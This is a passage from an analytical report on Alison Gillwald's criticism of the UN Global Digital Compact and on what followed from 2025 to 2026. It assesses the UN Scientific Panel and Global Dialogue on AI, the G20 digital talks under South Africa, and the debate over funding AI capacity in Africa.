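But most of their remedies would supply what poorer countries lack, and few would redistribute what richer countries and large companies already have. The institute made roughly the same complaint about the interim report in April. Gillwald's harsher tone in October is consistent with that complaint if she meant that the Advisory Body had overlooked the causes of inequality. But her actual words go further and give the Advisory Body less credit than her institute had six months earlier.

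"Tech solutionism" fits some parts of the Compact better than others. Governments presented open software and shared digital systems as "key drivers" of inclusion, but they also promised teacher training, adult education and household surveys, which are not technical fixes.

### How other critics judged the Compact

Konstantinos Komaitis of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, shares Gillwald's low opinion of the text. Writing in the same collection by Hendrix, he calls it weak on human rights, internet governance and connectivity, and says governments tried to do too much too fast. He and Gillwald disagree about the Compact's new bodies and procedures, which include a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue. Gillwald considers it fortunate that governments mandated ways to implement and monitor the Compact. Komaitis fears that the new bodies will move debate about the internet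 "deeper into the UN machine", where companies, engineers and civil society have less influence.

Komaitis and Gillwald each have a point, because they are worried about different losses. Komaitis notes that China and the G77, a large bloc of developing countries, jointly pushed for more state control. That control could shut out independent critics, particularly in countries that already silence them. But digital inequality has persisted throughout the two decades that the open forums Komaitis wants to protect have existed. Gillwald has reason to want a body in which African governments have votes, though she would have to trust those governments to vote in the interests of people who are barely online.

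ARTICLE 19, which campaigns for freedom of expression, was more positive about the content. Its law and policy director, Barbora Bukovská, welcomed the commitments on human rights and universal connectivity. She objected that the Compact could duplicate existing UN processes and that a non-binding agreement is hard to enforce against states or companies. Gillwald does not mention legal force in her statement. But her hopes depend on implementation, so the lack of any penalty for governments that do nothing is a serious problem for her position.

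The weakness is clearest in the treatment of companies. In 2023 Gillwald and her colleagues had asked for the corporations behind rapid AI development to answer to public authorities, and the Compact falls far short of that. Jan Rydzak of the World Benchmarking Alliance, which ranks companies on their social impact, counts ten appeals to technology companies in it. One is for help developing "industry accountability frameworks", which Rydzak thinks sounds like an invitation to self-regulation. Lauren Compere, an investor who otherwise welcomed the Compact, also says companies should not lead in designing the rules that hold them to account. Rydzak sees some use in the appeals, because campaigners can now cite a UN agreement when they press a company.

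IT for Change is closest to Gillwald on economics. It argues in Bot Populi that the negotiators relied on private investment to build infrastructure even though markets had already failed to get people online. It cites industry research from 2023 that found 5% of the world's population lived outside mobile broadband coverage, while 38% lived within it but did not use it. In Africa, the number of people covered but offline rose between 2014 and 2020.

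The first comparison is good evidence that coverage alone is not enough, as Gillwald had said in Kyoto. The African trend is weaker evidence than IT for Change suggests, because the usage gap can grow even while the number of people online rises quickly. If a network covers 40 people in a district of 100 and 20 of them use it, 20 are covered but offline. If coverage later reaches 80 people and 45 use it, the gap grows to 35, although more than twice as many people are online.

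The two also disagree about how much to settle globally. IT for Change wants each country to decide how data crosses its borders, and it warns that common rules could lock in the advantage of countries that already profit from data. Gillwald wants coordinated global rules for data as a public good. Her approach would suit a small state that cannot bargain with a large platform alone, but only if the common rules are better than those the state could write itself. IT for Change's caution looks reasonable after a year in which governments removed figures from their promises on broadband prices and skills.

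It also makes "our only hope" look too strong. IT for Change points to the G20's talks on taxing multinationals as another route to public money. Komaitis points to the 2025 review of the World Summit on the Information Society, the UN process that created the Internet Governance Forum and centres on development. Governments could also use domestic competition law or procurement, as Gillwald and her colleagues recommend. None of these is as broad as the Compact, but some could produce binding rules or revenue, which the Compact alone cannot.

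## What followed the Compact, 2025 to 2026

Gillwald said in October 2024 that much would depend on how governments and UN officials carried out the Compact. Within two years they had set up the two AI bodies it promised, but they had made much less progress on paying for AI capacity in poorer countries.

### The terms of the Panel and the Dialogue

In August 2025, the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, which created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of forty experts, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civil society. The United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning*, a draft from July 2025, gives a good idea of what the negotiators wanted.

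In that draft, the experts review existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, and publish one summary report a year. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". For example, the experts could say that AI systems work badly in most African languages, but could not tell governments to pay for better systems. The experts serve for three years in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. Military AI is outside the remit of both bodies.

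Gillwald had complained in Kyoto that published statistics on Africa rest on a few data points. The experts are restricted to summarising existing research, so their work will have the same gap. They can draw attention to it, but they have no mandate to run surveys.

The Dialogue lasts up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York. Its two co-chairs, one from a developing country and one from a developed country, write a summary of each session. The Dialogue cannot make binding decisions. Research ICT Africa's *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans* (2026) compares its influence to the Internet Governance Forum's, since both can set agendas and help develop norms. Under the draft, governments could decide whether to continue the two bodies when they review the Compact, in the Assembly session that opens in September 2027.

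Earlier in 2025, the UN had asked for views on the design of its AI governance mechanisms, and Research ICT Africa responded. Its notice, *RIA submits input on UN Global AI Governance mechanisms*, mentions recommendations on structure, operation and effectiveness but does not describe them. The notice names no author, so the submission cannot be taken as evidence of Gillwald's own views.

### The forty experts

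More than 2,600 people applied for the Panel through an open call, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). The Secretary-General recommended forty, whom the General Assembly appointed in February 2026. Cheney's *UN tech envoy talks AI governance and the private sector* (2026) reports that the United States and Paraguay voted against the appointments. The Panel's co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian AI researcher, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

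Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN technology envoy, told Cheney that the Panel has roughly equal numbers of members from the global North and South. At least three work at African universities: Tegawendé Bissyandé in Burkina Faso, Joyce Nakatumba-Nabende in Uganda and Vukosi Marivate in South Africa. They are listed in *AI for Development research partners appointed to the UN's new expert panel*, which covers only partners of IDRC, Canada's development research agency, so the Panel may have more African members.

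All three run laboratories in a programme funded by Canada and Britain. This supports the argument in Gillwald's 2023 submission that representation depends on capacity, since African AI research had funding before the UN sought African experts. It also means that the two governments helped determine which African researchers were well placed to apply.

### Geneva, July 2026

The Dialogue held its first working session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, after six months of consultations. El Salvador's and Estonia's ambassadors to the UN chaired it. The discussions covered AI's opportunities, gaps in access and capacity, safety, and human rights. A week earlier, the Panel had warned in a preliminary report that safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities.

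The organisers had received more than 1,500 written submissions. According to ITU, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. This partly supports Gillwald's preference for bodies in which states have a formal role. If the organisers had only counted submissions, the main concern of many poorer countries might have come second. But the published ranking does not separate African governments from others, and a government can want AI capacity without wanting to share its benefits fairly.

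Pria Chetty, Gillwald's successor, spoke for Research ICT Africa. According to Research ICT Africa's *Embedding justice from Geneva to South Africa the Sahel and onwards* (2026), she said that current approaches deepen inequality by extracting value from people and countries "without reciprocal benefit, input, or control". She asked governments to:

- base AI governance on human rights law, in a form that also serves economic and social justice
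- recognise that they cannot govern AI separately from data
- widen access to AI resources so that all countries can help create the systems they use
- adopt a global roadmap with measurable steps in a set order, endorsed by all the groups taking part

The roadmap would address a weakness of the Compact, from which governments had removed several numerical targets. But if companies must also endorse the roadmap, they can hold out for weaker steps, much as governments did in 2024.

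The statement is Chetty's and Research ICT Africa's, though Chetty's themes are close to Gillwald's. Gillwald is also not a named contributor to *AI Futures*, the collection the institute published for the Dialogue.

### Attendance and influence

The co-chairs counted 2,200 participants from more than 100 countries, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). Aneja and Gupta's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) notes that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa. The Dialogue has widened attendance, since the AI Advisory Body had found that many countries were not part of earlier initiatives.

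It is less clear that the newcomers had much influence. Baraka Matinde Magabe, a Tanzanian AI governance advocate, praised the range of people in Geneva but wrote that "meaningful inclusion extends beyond attendance". Magabe (2026), in *From Dialogue to Action*, wants African participants to shape agendas, not only respond to them. Sidgel (2026), in *Can the majority world keep up in the AI race?*, calls the Dialogue useful but says the realities of developing countries got "comparatively less attention". Sidgel, who runs a digital rights group in Nepal, could attend only because a Global Network Initiative project supported the trip. The July 2025 draft had left travel support for people from developing countries to voluntary donors.

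The Global Network Initiative published all of these assessments, so they are not a representative sample, but they agree on a specific problem. At a meeting the network held straight after the Dialogue, participants asked for more transparency about how the organisers shape the agenda and use submissions. Until the organisers explain this, an African group that submits a proposal cannot know whether anyone acted on it.

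The co-chairs' summary noted growing agreement that countries need to build "capacity, not access alone", according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Gillwald has argued for years that access is not enough, and the summary presents this view as common ground among governments. But none of its four areas of agreement concerns the market power of AI companies.

Research ICT Africa had already objected, in *Learning from the Just AI Conference* (2026), published days before the session, that the Dialogue's design did not explicitly include the political economy of AI, meaning who owns the technology and who profits from it. Aneja and Gupta reached a similar conclusion afterwards, finding that speakers and the Panel's report acknowledged concentrated power but seldom identified who was responsible for the resulting harm.

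They also object to the assumption that more access to AI is always good, a criticism close to Gillwald's complaint about "tech solutionism". The objection is fair where capacity-building means training officials to use one foreign company's products. It is less convincing as an argument against putting capacity first. Magabe lists affordable connections, computing power and good datasets among Tanzania's immediate needs, and a country without them will struggle to regulate foreign systems or build an alternative to them.

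The absence of the United States was probably a bigger obstacle. Many of the companies that Gillwald and her co-authors wanted to hold to account are American, so the Dialogue could discuss their conduct, but without the government that has the most power over them.

### Who pays for capacity

In the Compact, member states had asked the Secretary-General to develop voluntary ways of financing AI capacity-building. At the launch of the Dialogue in September 2025, Guterres named policy, science and capacity as the three pillars of the UN's work on AI. The Dialogue covers policy and the Panel science, but almost a year later there was still no fund for capacity. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, was still asking for "the establishment of the proposed Global Fund on AI" in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*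 (2026).

The South Centre wanted "measurable, financed, and auditable outcomes" but cited no money that any government had pledged or paid. The co-chairs called sustained investment essential but gave no figure. The July 2025 draft gave the new bodies no budget of their own. Governments told the Secretary-General to support them "within existing resources" and invited states, companies and foundations to contribute. The draft also required donors' contributions to be public, so outsiders could see whether AI companies were paying for a forum that discusses their conduct.

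Some smaller schemes came out of South Africa's year chairing the G20, a group of large economies. South Centre (2025) welcomed an AI for Africa Initiative, launched by the African Union and the South African presidency, and a Technology Policy Assistance Facility, which it credits to UNESCO. A Canadian official said in June 2025 that Canada was considering how its own programmes could support such schemes, but did not mention an amount.

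In Research ICT Africa's *A networked approach to capacity building*, Gill recommends that countries share datasets, evidence and investments to make better use of limited money. Sharing works better for data than for computing power, since two laboratories cannot use the same chip at full capacity at the same time. It can keep expensive machines in use, but someone still has to buy them. SAIIA, a South African think tank, goes further in *Who Writes AI's Rules When Someone Else Owns the Machines?*, arguing that whoever owns the machines "sets the terms for everyone else".

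For now, much of the support comes from individual donors. Research ICT Africa says it could not have advised South Africa's G20 presidency without money from Britain's foreign ministry and IDRC, the same two bodies that fund the three African panellists' laboratories. The presidency therefore relied on foreign money for African expertise, and a well-designed UN fund could have reduced that dependence. This does not show that the donors influenced the institute's advice.

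### Gillwald and the G20

In 2025 Gillwald worked mainly on the G20. She was a technical adviser to South Africa's presidency on its digital economy working group and its AI task force, and led her institute's support for the presidency throughout the year.

In June 2025 she moderated a session at the Internet Governance Forum on cooperation between the G20 and the G7, a smaller group of rich democracies. The Forum's captions for the session, *Advancing Rights-Respecting AI Governance and Digital Inclusion through G7 and G20* (2025), are rough, but her main points are clear. She said that countries in the global majority, a term for the developing world, are often shut out of meaningful participation in these talks even though AI-driven change affects them most.

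Sabhanaz Rashid Diya of the Tech Global Institute, a Canadian non-profit, wanted the G7 to develop shared principles, grounded in human rights law, for moving data across borders. Gillwald objected, as she had in Addis Ababa, that this approach usually relied too much on individual privacy. She said that more than half of Africa's population is offline and that the main harm there is exclusion, which privacy rules do not address. She also doubted that free flows of data could be fair while most of the traffic leaves the continent.

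Gillwald repeated her case for demand-side valuation and said regulators needed new skills as well as engineers. She pointed out that the G7 and G20 are not standing bodies, so each presidency has to set up the process again. Alison O'Beirne, the Canadian official, agreed that continuity was difficult because every new presidency is under pressure to produce its own initiatives. India, Brazil and South Africa had held the G20 presidency in turn and built on one another's digital work, and the United States was next.

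In September 2025, before South Africa handed over the G20 presidency, the United States rejected the declaration proposed at the digital ministers' meeting in Cape Town. South Africa issued a chair's declaration instead, which lacked the other members' joint endorsement. Research ICT Africa says a "binding commitment" was lost, but that is too strong because G20 declarations have no legal force.

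The AI task force's outcome document kept some of what Gillwald wanted. South Centre praised it for recognising that data inequalities "perpetuate invisibility and discrimination", which is very close to her argument about people missing from data. But Gillwald (2026), in *From Davos to New Delhi, Rupture of Global Order Tests AI Governance*, says the chair's statements kept few actions on solidarity, equality and sustainability. Her complaint is consistent with South Centre's praise, since a document can recognise a problem without committing anyone to act on it.

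Besides the United States, Gillwald blames Western democracies and multilateral agencies, which she says worked together to dilute the agenda under the threat of American funding cuts. She was close enough to the talks to know, but she had also spent a year working for the side that lost, and her essay gives no examples of what particular governments or agencies did. The American rejection in Cape Town is better documented, and under a consensus rule one refusal was enough to block agreement.

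The United States also voted against the list of experts for the UN's Scientific Panel, but the General Assembly appointed them by majority vote. African states can therefore use majority voting at the UN to get around a powerful opponent, which they cannot do in the G20. This works best, though, for things the UN can do alone, such as appointing experts. A majority cannot make the United States attend the Dialogue, pay into a fund or regulate its companies.

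In September 2025 the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, named Gillwald to a 26-member academic body for an initial two-year term, according to ITU (2025). The body will write policy briefs on emerging technologies. ITU helps run the Dialogue's secretariat, so her advice could reach people who organise the Dialogue, though the academic body has no formal part in it.

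### The World Summit review

Governments were also conducting a twenty-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society, the process that led to the Internet Governance Forum. Research ICT Africa (2025) commented on the first draft that October. Gillwald had stepped down from her executive role by then and did not sign the comments, but many of them continue the work she led.

The institute asked for measures of digital inclusion that go beyond counting connections, and for more support for community networks, partly through universal service funds. It proposed language encouraging governments to redistribute digital value "through fair taxation and benefit-sharing", reviving an idea from the 2023 submission. It also wanted the Forum to coordinate with the UN's new work on AI, since overlapping bodies duplicate effort and give inconsistent advice. This matters particularly to small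 delegations, which cannot send specialists to every meeting.

The draft already proposed making the Forum permanent, which the institute welcomed. The General Assembly made it permanent when it concluded the review in December 2025, so governments no longer need to renew the Forum's mandate.

### Gillwald in 2026

Gillwald published her essay on the G20 on 17 February 2026, days after the Panel's members began their terms. She mentions neither the Panel nor the Dialogue in it, and she is not known to have assessed either in 2026.

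The essay gives some idea of the standard she might apply. She calls for fundamental reform of multilateral institutions, with the "equal participation of sovereign states" that are committed to redressing inequality. The Dialogue gives governments equal seats but does not require that commitment. She also quotes with approval a 2025 statement in which the BRICS countries, a group of large emerging economies, warned that a proliferation of governance initiatives may worsen existing imbalances. One could apply that warning to the Panel and the Dialogue, though Gillwald does not.

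Her latest known appointment is at home in South Africa, where she and Marivate joined an expert panel in May 2026 to review the draft national AI policy, according to CSIR, a research council. ITWeb reports that the panel advises the minister and the department then redrafts the policy. A national policy can set conditions for public procurement and competition that the UN bodies cannot impose.

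UN Secretary-General Guterres opened the Geneva session by asking countries to "turn global participation into global action", according to ITU. More than five hundred of the written submissions supported continuing the process after July. The next Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027, as Sidgel notes, a few months before the Assembly session in which governments could decide whether to keep it.
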